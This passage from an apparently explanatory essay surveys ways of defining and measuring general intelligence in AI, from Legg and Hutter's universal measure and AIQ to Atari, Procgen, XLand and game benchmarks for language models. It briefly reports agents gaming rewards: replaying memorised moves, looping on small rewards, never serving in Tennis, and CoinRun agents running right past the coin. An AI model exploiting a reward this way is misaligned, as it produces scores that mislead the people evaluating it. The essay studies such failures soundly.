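All this helps someone who accepts a bias towards simplicity, but it doesn't make a claim of generality independent of weights. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a claim that a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI) is undefined without specifying the tasks, how often each occurs, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make such a claim false. This is a serious problem for pass-or-fail claims, because a system that barely meets a threshold can fall below it. It matters less for averages such as Υ. If rewards lie between 0 and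 1, moving 1% of the weight to other environments changes the average by at most 0.01.

### Is generality the wrong goal?

Yann LeCun, one of the makers of MNIST, goes further. According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he called human generality "simply an illusion", because we notice only the problems we can imagine. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that evolution fitted people for a limited set of tasks, and that we call ourselves general because we judge ourselves by those tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can play far better.

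Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". An agent that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so it will lose to a system that concentrates on a few. They want researchers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at any human task and learn useful tasks beyond human reach. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns.

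Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, replied to LeCun's earlier remarks that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it has to learn. But he argued that human brains are still extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data they could in theory learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have unlimited time or memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

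The two camps disagree less about human beings than they seem to. Legg and Hutter themselves suspected that people might not have especially high universal intelligence, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Both camps also agree that finite systems must make trade-offs.

The objection that Υ isn't feasible is less convincing. A scale can be useful even if nobody reaches the top, and Υ scores weak agents as well as strong ones. An agent also doesn't have to divide its energy equally among infinitely many tasks, because nearly all the weight lies on a finite number of them. When tasks share some structure, learning one can help with another, as Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that specialists always win.

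Their alternative also needs weights. It covers tasks outside the human range only if those tasks have "utility", but it doesn't define that word. If one system quickly learns to fold proteins and another quickly learns to fold laundry, we can't say which is more adaptable overall without deciding how much each task matters. Their argument does show that people often say "general" without stating a range of tasks.

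In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched an institute for essays on AGI, with Legg as one of its three directors. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition covers a far narrower range than all computable environments, and it is open to LeCun's complaint that it treats human abilities as the standard. Its advantage is that people can check a system for particular abilities and find out which are missing.

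### Computability, rewards, time and lookup tables

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Trying all the shorter programs doesn't work, since some run forever and no general method can tell which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, but in practice they can check only for particular patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of checks, someone could design a regular sequence that passed them all. This reply justifies the definition, but a tester still needs computable approximations, which have their own flaws.

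Another objection is that the definition has the environment issue rewards. That works in a game, where the environment can keep score, but the pain of touching something hot arises inside the person. If agents controlled their own rewards, however, the best one would give itself the maximum. Legg and Hutter agree that a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system that monitors the environment and issues rewards. They include this system in the environment for convenience, which seems harmless.

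A deeper problem is that Υ reflects ability only when the agent uses it to get reward. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI that makes the same calculations but always picks the action with the lowest expected reward. It needs as much skill as AIXI but gets the lowest possible score. A low Υ can therefore mean that an agent is incapable or that it has a different goal.

Υ also doesn't depend on how much computation an agent uses. Other researchers, including Pei Wang and Ray Kurzweil, make limited resources part of their definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter disagree. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Their measure does penalize slow learning, since an agent may lose reward at each step it spends learning. But the agent and the environment take turns, so the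 environment waits however long the agent thinks. An agent that needed an hour to decide when to brake a car could still get a perfect score. The rat example is a good argument against rewarding small brains, but it doesn't justify ignoring delays that would cause failure in the real world.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It could pass Turing's test, yet few people would call it intelligent. A lookup table can also score highly on Υ. Leike and Hutter show that a table of AIXI's actions for a long enough opening period scores as close to AIXI as one likes, because the rewards after that period add almost nothing. Legg and Hutter accept this consequence. They say that a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments is extraordinarily capable, and they don't mind how it succeeds.

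Their answer is reasonable for someone who only wants to know what a machine can do. The table is also far too large to build in practice. If the environment can send ten different signals at each step, a table for just 20 steps needs more than 10<sup>20</sup> entries, and somebody would have to work out what to put in them. But a table that covered only the environments in a particular test might be small enough to build.

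## Attempts to turn the universal definition into a usable test

Nobody can use Υ directly as a test, because it is a sum over infinitely many environments and the agent may spend forever in each. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) examined each part of the sum to see what a tester would have to replace. Most of the replacements also affect what the test measures.

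### Sampling, time and rewards

The obvious first step is to draw a limited number of environments at random, with simpler ones more likely, but a few very simple environments would then dominate the sample. An environment with a one-bit program would come up about half the time, and the 16 or so environments with programs of four bits or less would make up about 95% of the draws. If the tester bans repeats, the sample becomes little more than a list of environments in order of simplicity.

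Many of the simplest environments also can't distinguish between agents. If the reward never changes, for example, every agent gets the same score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore keep only reward-sensitive environments, where at every point the agent's next few actions can still affect its total reward. An agent may make a mistake it can't undo, but it never reaches a point where its actions can no longer affect its total.

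They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a related measure devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. With a base-2 logarithm, doubling the running time adds one bit of complexity. Testers can calculate this measure, at least in principle, because they can stop waiting for any program that has run too long to be the simplest. For environments, the relevant time is the longest delay before a response, so the measure also assigns a lower probability to environments that keep the agent waiting.

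Rewards need adjusting too. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward at 1, so the average reward per step shrinks towards zero as a test goes on. If the cap is removed and rewards are never negative, even a random agent builds up a large total just by staying in the test. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let each reward range from −1 to 1 and required environments to be balanced, so that random play earns zero on average.

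In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, another holds a black ball, and the third is empty. The robot gains 1 for pressing the white ball's button, loses 1 for the black ball's, and gets 0 for the empty cell's. The white ball is in the first cell half the time and the black ball is never there, so a robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5. Always pressing the second averages −0.25, as does always pressing the third. Random pressing therefore averages 0, while a robot that learns to follow the white ball gets 1 every time.

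### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo had already built a practical test for a simpler case, in which the test-taker only has to predict. His C-test, introduced with a colleague in 1998, consists of letter series much like those in IQ tests, except that a computer generates them and grades their complexity by Levin's measure. The series a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m, since each letter is three places after the last. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g, since it alternates between one series going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and another going forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

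Any short series fits many rules. For example, 2, 4, 6, 8 can be followed by 10 or by 58. The C-test uses only series for which no other rule is close in complexity to the simplest one. This makes the right answer depend less on the examiner's taste and on the choice of reference machine, but it takes a lot of computing. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) reports that finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

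People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. This is a good result because the C-test's difficulty levels come from a mathematical theory, whereas psychologists usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on people. But the correlation, like those behind g, was found in people and may not hold for machines. Hernández-Orallo planned to give the test to machines as well, until Sanghi and Dowe's narrow keyword program did reasonably well on this kind of question. The C-test also leaves out exploration and planning, because the test-taker's answers don't affect what comes next.

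The C-test uses items chosen by difficulty and, unlike Υ, gives no extra weight to easy ones. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) extended this idea to interactive tasks. He based a task's difficulty on the complexity of an acceptable way of doing it, rather than on the complexity of the environment.

### A test that can stop at any moment

A tester who knows nothing about the agent can't tell how hard the environments should be or how long to spend on each. A sleepy animal and a fast program need very different tests, but if the tester picks a different one for each, the scores won't be comparable. The 2010 paper's answer is an anytime test, which adjusts itself by the same rules for everyone and gives a rough score whenever the tester stops it. It works like this:

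1. Start with a complexity level of 1 and a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Choose an unused environment, balanced and reward-sensitive, at about the current complexity. If none is left, raise the level by 1.
3. Let the agent act until the slot ends, and record its average reward.
4. Change the complexity level by half that reward, as a proportion. At level 10, an average reward of 0.4 raises the level to 12, and an average of −0.2 in the next environment lowers it to 10.8.
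5. Make the time slot 50% longer and go back to step 2.

The score is the average reward over all the environments used so far.

Some of the details prevent cheating. The level changes in proportion to the agent's reward, so an agent has to lose a lot of reward to get back to the easy levels. If the level always moved by a fixed amount, an agent could do very well in an easy environment, narrowly fail the next to get another easy one, and repeat this for a respectable average. An agent could also act at random until it happened to be ahead and then stop. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore discount recent rewards when an agent stops early. If it takes ten actions in the first half of a time slot and then does nothing, only the first five count.

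Speed can have a large effect on the score. A person who needs four seconds per action will get through about 50 environments in a 20-minute test, but the first 38 will end before she has done anything, and each adds a zero to her average. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to matter more in short tests. They allow testers who know something about the test-taker to begin with longer slots, but this reintroduces some of the tailoring the test was designed to avoid.

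### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning program. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of how much reward each action will lead to in each situation, and corrects them as rewards come in. In this version of the test, the exercises did not adapt to the test-taker, and speed didn't count.

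Each environment was a handful of cells joined by links. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones. The test-taker could see all the cells but wasn't told which character was which. To do well, it had to identify Good, work out Good's route and keep meeting Good. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, and Q-learning received the same information as data. Each test-taker did seven exercises, which grew from three cells and 20 moves to nine cells and 80 moves.

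People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259. The published statistics imply a margin of error of roughly 0.07 either way, so chance could easily produce a gap that small. The experiment was too small to show which did better, but large enough to make a big human advantage very unlikely. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, with a correlation between complexity and reward of −0.44 for Q-learning and −0.26 for people, so the complexity measure tracked some kind of difficulty.

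The researchers wrote that they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent at all, and blamed the test for making it look as intelligent as a person. They had chosen Q-learning's settings by trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind, which gave it some help. But they thought the main fault was how they sampled the environments, because favouring simple patterns left no room for rich interaction. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that the environments were small enough for Q-learning to cover in its table, and that people couldn't use what they learned in one exercise in the next. Good and Evil also never reacted to the test-taker. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

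These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. Rejecting a test because it gives an unexpected result is also risky, since the researchers would learn nothing new from a test that could only confirm their ranking. Here they had good independent grounds for rejecting it. People can do many things that a table of action values can't, and a test that doesn't detect such a large difference measures something much narrower than general ability.

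### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Shane Legg and Joel Veness stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), uses randomly generated computer programs as environments. They don't need to calculate any environment's complexity, because a generator that picks symbols at random until it picks an end marker already produces short programs more often.

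Their reference machine runs a tiny programming language called BF. It has eight instructions, which move along a tape of cells, change the number in a cell, read input, write output or repeat a section. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They then proceed as follows:

1. Generate a random program, remove pointless code such as a step right followed by a step left, and discard the program if it lacks an instruction to read or to write.
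2. Give the program the agent's latest action and its earlier ones as input, and run it. If it takes more than 1,000 steps to respond, discard it.
3. Treat the first symbol it writes as the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the second as the observation.
4. Repeat this for a fixed number of turns, up to 100,000, and record the agent's reward.
5. Run the program again with the sign of every reward reversed, which gives random play an expected score of zero.
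6. Average the results over thousands of programs.

For example, the three-symbol program `,..` reads the agent's action and writes it out twice, as the reward and as the observation. If the machine uses five symbols, one action always earns 100 and another always loses 100, so an agent only has to learn which action earns the reward.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, mostly on 10,000 programs each. The table lists the agents from lowest to highest score with 100,000 turns per program. The last two columns show how far the scores in a replication by Ondřej Vadinský, of the University of Economics in Prague, were above or below the originals.

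| Agent | How it chooses actions | Difference at 1,000 turns | Difference at 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | By chance | – | – |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| Q(0) | Basic Q-learning | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Q(λ) | Q-learning that also credits earlier actions for a reward | −0.3 | −1.0 |
| HLQ(λ) | The same, but adjusts its own learning rate | −0.5 | −1.1 |
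| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning to predict the environment and simulating possible futures | +3.5 | −4.3 |

Most researchers would have predicted the original order. MC-AIXI came first only in long runs, because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Legg and Veness admit that no such experiment can prove that a test of intelligence is correct. But the order shows that a rough approximation to Υ behaves as expected from the theory, including for MC-AIXI, which was designed to approximate the agent with the highest possible Υ.

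They also changed the number of symbols on the tape and got much the same results, which suggested that small changes to the reference machine don't matter much. Vadinský's *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) found that the number of symbols did have some effect. His earlier slides, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), report that as the number of possible actions grew, most agents' scores fell and the ranking changed. He suggests he may have tuned the agents too closely to the five-symbol machine. With five symbols the original ranking held, though MC-AIXI's scores differed by several points, perhaps because Legg and Veness hadn't published its settings. The differences in the table come from the same slides.

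In the slides, versions of MC-AIXI that planned only one step ahead averaged about 40 in the longest runs, while those that planned further averaged about 49. AIQ can therefore detect at least one ability, planning ahead, that Legg and Hutter expected a good measure to reward. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall, but noted that the differences between agents were small and that its environments may not yet be complex enough.

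### What random programs leave out

Legg and Veness looked through some of their environments and found that programs of fewer than five symbols weren't very interesting, while many with 30 symbols or more were incomprehensible. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) complain that the individual items in random-program tests are mostly meaningless, so a developer can't tell from a low score what the system is bad at. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to improve a system, but it doesn't make the overall score wrong.

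The rarity of structured worlds is a bigger problem. Suppose the shortest program for a simple village, with a few inhabitants who remember favours, takes 1,000 bits. A tester drawing programs at random would expect to find it about once in 10<sup>301</sup> attempts. A larger sample or a faster computer won't help. The definition includes the environments people find natural, with lasting objects and other minds, but they will practically never appear in the test.

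Testers can deliberately include other agents or a physical world in the test. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) studied how learning programs cooperated and competed when placed among other agents of varying intelligence. Legg and Veness suggest a reference machine with three-dimensional space and simple physics built in, or even one that resembles the real world. Either approach would give more relevant scores, but testers would again be choosing what the test contains, which the universal definition was meant to avoid.

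A few researchers have continued to work on AIQ. Vadinský (2018), in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, called it the most suitable practical test of its kind, despite its limits. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, a 2023 workshop paper, extended it to newer kinds of learning program, as did Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*. But according to Pereyda and Holder, no framework for measuring a system's intelligence has been widely adopted.

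Testing a language model this way would take a lot of computing time. Running ten thousand programs for 100,000 turns each requires a billion actions, and a model that took one second per action would need more than 30 years, though testers could run many copies at once. Letter series like those in the C-test would take far less computing time, but they measure only prediction. Hernández-Orallo has since worked on scales for separate abilities.

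Pereyda and Holder's own measure, also abbreviated AIQ, combines existing tests instead of using random programs. It represents each test as a point in space. The point's distance from the origin reflects the test's complexity, estimated from how large a neural network has to be to reach each level of performance. Tests that require different abilities lie in different directions. The measure then moves each point towards the origin according to a system's score on that test, and the system's AIQ is the volume enclosed by the resulting points and the origin.

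This measure rewards breadth more strongly than an average does. If two equally complex tests are at right angles, a system with full marks on one and zero on the other encloses no area, while a system with half marks on both encloses a quarter of the maximum, even though their averages are equal. So far Pereyda and Holder have tried the measure only on simple tasks, such as MNIST and balancing a pole, and have left larger systems for later. They also acknowledge that the distances between tests depend on which programs they use to measure them.

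## Suites of games, and the difference between many environments and new ones

Joel Veness, who built the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient with Legg, also worked on a test that chooses environments in nearly the opposite way, by using video games that people had already designed for fun. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, including Veness, wrote in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) that tests based on algorithmic theory needed much more work before they could be as practical as a large set of games made by people.

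A good score across many games may mean that a general method works on many games when retrained on each one, or that a general agent, a single trained system, can play them all. Neither implies that the agent could play a game it wasn't trained on, which is what most people would want to know.

### Rules supplied at the start

In the International General Game Playing Competition, which began in 2005, a program receives the rules of each game only just before playing it. The rules are written in a logical language, and the program has a fixed time to process them before play starts. The rules of tic-tac-toe, for instance, list nine blank squares, let a player mark a blank square on their turn, and award 100 points for a line of three, 50 for a draw and none for a loss. The program has to work out that the centre square is useful. AAAI's *General Game Playing Competition* (2010) describes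 a contest on "previously unseen games". Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, credit the event with reviving interest in general problem solving after decades of specialised game programs.

Deep Blue couldn't have entered the competition, and a store of chess openings wouldn't have helped a program that did. But the original rule language covered only finite games with no hidden information, and both conditions help searching ahead work well. Programs also received the exact rules, so they didn't have to learn them or interpret images. The competition therefore tested programs on new games, but only from a narrow class.

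### Atari and the general method

The Arcade Learning Environment runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, without giving the agent their rules. The agent gets only the picture on the screen, 18 joystick actions and a reward when the score changes. Bellemare and colleagues wanted games that were varied, interesting and made by someone else. The last condition matters because researchers who write their own test problems tend to write ones that suit their methods.

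They also tuned their learning programs on five games and tested them on 50 others picked at random from a list. One program, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest. Tuning it on all the games would have hidden that drop. Each program still learned every test game from scratch, so the split tested the design of the method rather than the skill of a trained agent.

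In 2015 DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, made Atari the field's standard test. DQN replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network that takes the last few frames as input. Training on consecutive frames works poorly because they are nearly identical, so DQN stores its experience and trains on random samples of it. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, report that it beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games, using the same settings for every game. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

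Agents remained below human level in some games for another five years. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to earn its first point, so one that learns only from points has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, long after the mistake. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) addressed both problems by training 32 ways of playing at once. Some earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, while others are rewarded only for the score, and they differ in how much weight they give to later rewards. A controller favours whichever has recently done best in that game. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human reference score in all 57 games of the standard set.

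Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years of play at normal speed. The human tester had practised each game for about two hours. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that cut the number of frames needed by a factor of 200, which still leaves more than two months of continuous play.

### Human-normalised scores and how to average them

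A point in one game has nothing to do with a point in another, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score is

100% × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

Random play gets 0% and the human reference player gets 100%. In Skiing, random play scores about −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect run −3,272, so a perfect run gets only 108%. In other games, a player that never tires can keep scoring points almost without limit, so an agent can get thousands of per cent.

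That makes averages misleading. Suppose agent A scores 50% on the first four of five games and 3,000% on the fifth, while agent B scores 0% on the first two and 150% on the other three.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 640% | 90% |
| Median | 50% | 150% |
| Mean with each score capped at 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Geometric mean, counting zeros as 1% | 113% | 20% |

A's mean score is superhuman, although A is half as good as a person at four of the five games. B can't play two of the games at all, but its median score is still superhuman. Capping the scores stops a very high score in one game from offsetting failure in another, but then the two agents tie. The geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together, greatly lowers B's score for its failures but still gives A a generous one.

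Real agents change places in the same way. These are some of the results that Badia and colleagues give for Agent57, MuZero and R2D2, an earlier DeepMind program:

| Summary over 57 games | Agent57 | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 4,622% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 1,936% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 50% | 0.03% |
| Games above the human score | 57 | 52 | 51 |

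MuZero ranks first on the mean and the median but last on every measure that reflects its worst games, such as Venture, where it did no better than random play. It is the best choice for the highest typical score, but the bottom rows matter more for a claim about breadth.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, add that many published comparisons were partly luck. Training on a full suite takes so much computation that researchers usually repeat it only three to ten times. When the team trained five methods 100 times each on a 26-game version of the benchmark, the median score became stable only after 50 to 100 runs. They recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of all runs and averages the rest. This works well for comparing two methods but poorly for detecting narrowness, because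 it discards the low scores that would reveal it.

The 100% mark is questionable too. DeepMind called its reference player a professional games tester, but Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the same baseline a beginner's. On the usual scale, the human world records have a median of about 4,400%. When Toromanoff and colleagues set the records as 100% instead, the median score of Rainbow, then a leading program, fell from about 200% to 4.2%. Part of the gap is due to time limits, since record-holders played for hours and researchers usually stopped the programs after 30 minutes at most. The records show that "superhuman" was the wrong word for most games. But using them as a standard of general ability would require one program to match dozens of specialists, which no single person could do either.

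A high score may not even come from skill at the game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out that the original Atari games contain no randomness, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence of moves and replaying it without looking at the screen. They propose "sticky actions", where the console sometimes repeats the previous action, which disrupts a memorised sequence. Some agents also collect small rewards in an endless loop instead of pursuing the game's main goal. In Tennis, one of the best early strategies was to avoid losing points by never serving.

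### One network for many games

Agent57 is a general method, but its makers trained a separate copy for each game, so the copy trained on Skiing can't play Boxing. In 2022 DeepMind tried to build a general agent with Gato, a single network that plays Atari games, captions pictures, holds a conversation and stacks blocks with a robot arm. Gato converts words, pixels, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of symbols and learns to predict the next symbol. DeepMind trained it on 604 control tasks and reported that it reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. In the same year, Google researchers trained one network to play more than 40 Atari games at close to the human reference level.

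Both networks learned mainly from recordings of other programs playing. For Gato, researchers first had to train a specialist program for nearly every task, and Gato then learned to imitate them all. Fitting these skills into one network is an achievement, because skills that share a network can interfere with one another. But 604 separate specialists, with a program to recognise the task and run the right one, would have scored higher.

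Gato would differ from the folder if its old skills helped it with a new task. DeepMind tested this by leaving a few tasks out of its training, then giving Gato a limited number of demonstrations of each. The earlier training helped with some of these tasks, but was little or no help with the Atari game Boxing, which looks and plays quite differently from the other games.

### New levels of a familiar game

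Atari agents are trained and tested on the same screens. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to separate training from testing. The player runs from left to right past obstacles and collects a coin at the far end. A program generates as many levels as needed, so the researchers could train agents on one set and test them on another. The generalisation gap is the training score minus the test score. If an agent finishes 95% of its training levels and 70% of new ones, the gap is 25 percentage points.

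The researchers trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels. The gap between training and test performance was large below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. Agents that met a new level every time did best on the test. This is a lot of practice for a simple game, since a person who has played a handful of such levels can usually manage the next one. Bigger networks narrowed the gap, and so did adding random actions during training, perhaps because they stop an agent from following a memorised route.

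The follow-up was Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents had to train on as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on the training ones. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* reports that agents needed 500 to 1,000 levels just to begin coping with new ones.

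One Procgen experiment casts doubt on a lot of earlier Atari work. The researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as an Atari game presents them. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games, which looked like progress, but when the researchers shuffled the levels, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

A small gap between training and test scores shows that an agent generalizes well only if the test score is also high. An agent that fails every level has a gap of zero, and in some Procgen games the gap was small only because agents did badly on both training and test levels.

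New levels also come from the same generator as the old ones, so they share its regularities. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it in 2022, agents trained on the original levels often ran past it to the end wall. They had learned to go right, which earned the same reward in training as collecting the coin. Testing them on thousands more levels from the original generator could not have revealed the difference. Each Procgen agent also trains on the game it will be tested on, so even a perfect score would show success on new levels but not on new games.

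### New games from a generator

DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, generates the games too. It builds small three-dimensional worlds and combines simple conditions into goals, such as standing near a purple cube while keeping an opponent away from a yellow ball. The agent sees the world in first person and receives a description of the goal. DeepMind trained agents on about 3.4 million different tasks, then tested them on tasks it had held back, including hand-designed versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

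With no further training, the agents earned at least some reward in nearly every generated test task that was possible. That is an easy standard to meet, and the agents often met it by moving objects around until they happened to reach the goal. This is a sensible approach in an unfamiliar world, but it works only if mistakes do little harm.

A later version hides some of the rules. For instance, touching one object with another might turn them both into a third, and the player has to find this out by trying. DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, introduced in 2023, gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, although its network no longer changes. Its results improved within minutes, and on tasks DeepMind had designed by hand, it improved about as fast as human players. This is close to the dynamic test Legg and Hutter wanted, in which the examiner measures improvement as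 well as the first answer.

XLand has far more games than anyone could list, but they all have the same few kinds of object, the same physics and the same kinds of condition, so an agent that mastered them all might still play Pac-Man badly.

Newer agents start with general knowledge instead. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepMind's generalist agent for virtual worlds, which is built on the language model Gemini. The agent plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse, and it follows instructions in ordinary language. DeepMind tested it in games it had not been trained to play and in worlds produced by Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a scene one can walk through. SIMA 2 did much better than its predecessor in unfamiliar games.

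Generated worlds aren't limited to a fixed set of objects, but they are harder to score, because a scene generated from a sentence has no built-in points counter. When SIMA 2 practises by itself, one Gemini model proposes the tasks and another scores the attempts. If SIMA 2 and the scoring model make the same error about what counts as success, the score won't reveal it.

### Language models and games made for people

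Google and its subsidiary Kaggle, which hosts data-science contests, launched the Game Arena platform in August 2025 with a chess tournament that o3 won. Knockout tournaments are noisy, so the official ranking is based on matches between every pair of models. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promises more than a hundred matches per pair. With a hundred matches, the margin of error on a win rate is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the results can separate strong models from weak ones but can't rank models of similar strength.

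In February 2026 the arena added poker, which involves risk and hidden cards, and Werewolf, in which players work out from conversation who is secretly working against the group. According to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf on 22 January, partly because they noticed when a player's votes didn't match their claims. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that the two models led in all the games.

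If the same models lead in chess, bluffing and persuasion, that is weak evidence of something like the general factor in human test scores. It is weak because there are only three games, and the two leaders are closely related models from the company that runs the arena. The ranking also only compares models with each other, so the best Werewolf player among ten models could still lose to most people.

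*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people directly and draws on a much wider range of games. The team's ideal test would cover every game that people might design for other people to enjoy. They prefer this to sampling all computable games, because nobody would ever build or want to play most of those, which would be much like the random programs that Legg and Veness found either dull or incomprehensible. One member of the team, José Hernández-Orallo, had spent years on tests of that kind.

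They made their first 100 games as follows:

1. Collect the top games from Apple's App Store in 15 countries, and popular independent games from Steam, a shop for computer games.
2. Keep the ones with high ratings and many reviews, and have a language model pick those that would work as short games with a score.
3. Have another model write a simplified version of each game for a web browser.
4. Play it, describe what is wrong, and let the model fix it, until the game works.

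The process takes about half an hour per game. The team recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes per game, and tested seven models from 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models respond too slowly to play live, so the harness paused the game every second, gave the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for its next moves.

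The best model scored 8.5% of the human median, and the top six models were too close to rank. That figure is a geometric mean across games, with a minimum score of 1% for each game, so the model's scores in individual games can be far from 8.5%. Models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games. If the best model got the minimum score in 35 games, its geometric mean in the other 65 was about 27%. In a few easy games, models beat the typical person.

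The models did worst in games that demanded memory, planning, or working out how an unfamiliar world behaves, and games that combined several demands were especially hard. The harness's one-second delay in showing them pictures is unlikely to explain most of the gap. It would hurt a player in a fast game, but the models did about equally badly in puzzles and turn-based games.

Developers have since replaced all seven models with much stronger ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. The test's design will stay useful for longer, because it measures both whether a single model can play many games and whether it can play new ones. Each model had to play all 100 games, and none had practised these versions.

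### When a known suite becomes one task

A developer who knows the 57 Atari games in advance can think of them as a single game that opens on one of 57 screens. Getting good at it is a narrow task, though a very large one. In terms of Legg and Hutter's formula, the suite gives each of its games a weight of 1/57 and every other environment a weight of zero.

Machado and colleagues saw this risk in 2017. Bellemare's team had tuned their methods on one set of games and tested them on another, but later researchers often tuned theirs on the whole suite, and some tuned them separately for each game. Methods tuned on one suite did sometimes work on others. PPO, a learning method, also did well on Atari with settings tuned on Procgen. But Rainbow, which had been a leading method on Atari, learned almost nothing on Procgen with its usual settings. Cobbe's team had to modify it before it worked, and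 even then it was less consistent than PPO. A high score on a known suite is therefore some evidence that a method is general, but the evidence is weaker the more people have adapted the method to that suite.

Counting games also exaggerates variety. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games fairly early, but earlier programs had also beaten most of them, so those 51 can't all have posed different problems. Researchers learned more from the few games that required long exploration or patience than they would have from another dozen shooting games. All 57 games also use the same joystick and ran on a console with 128 bytes of memory. A smaller suite might be a broader test if programs failed at its games for different reasons.

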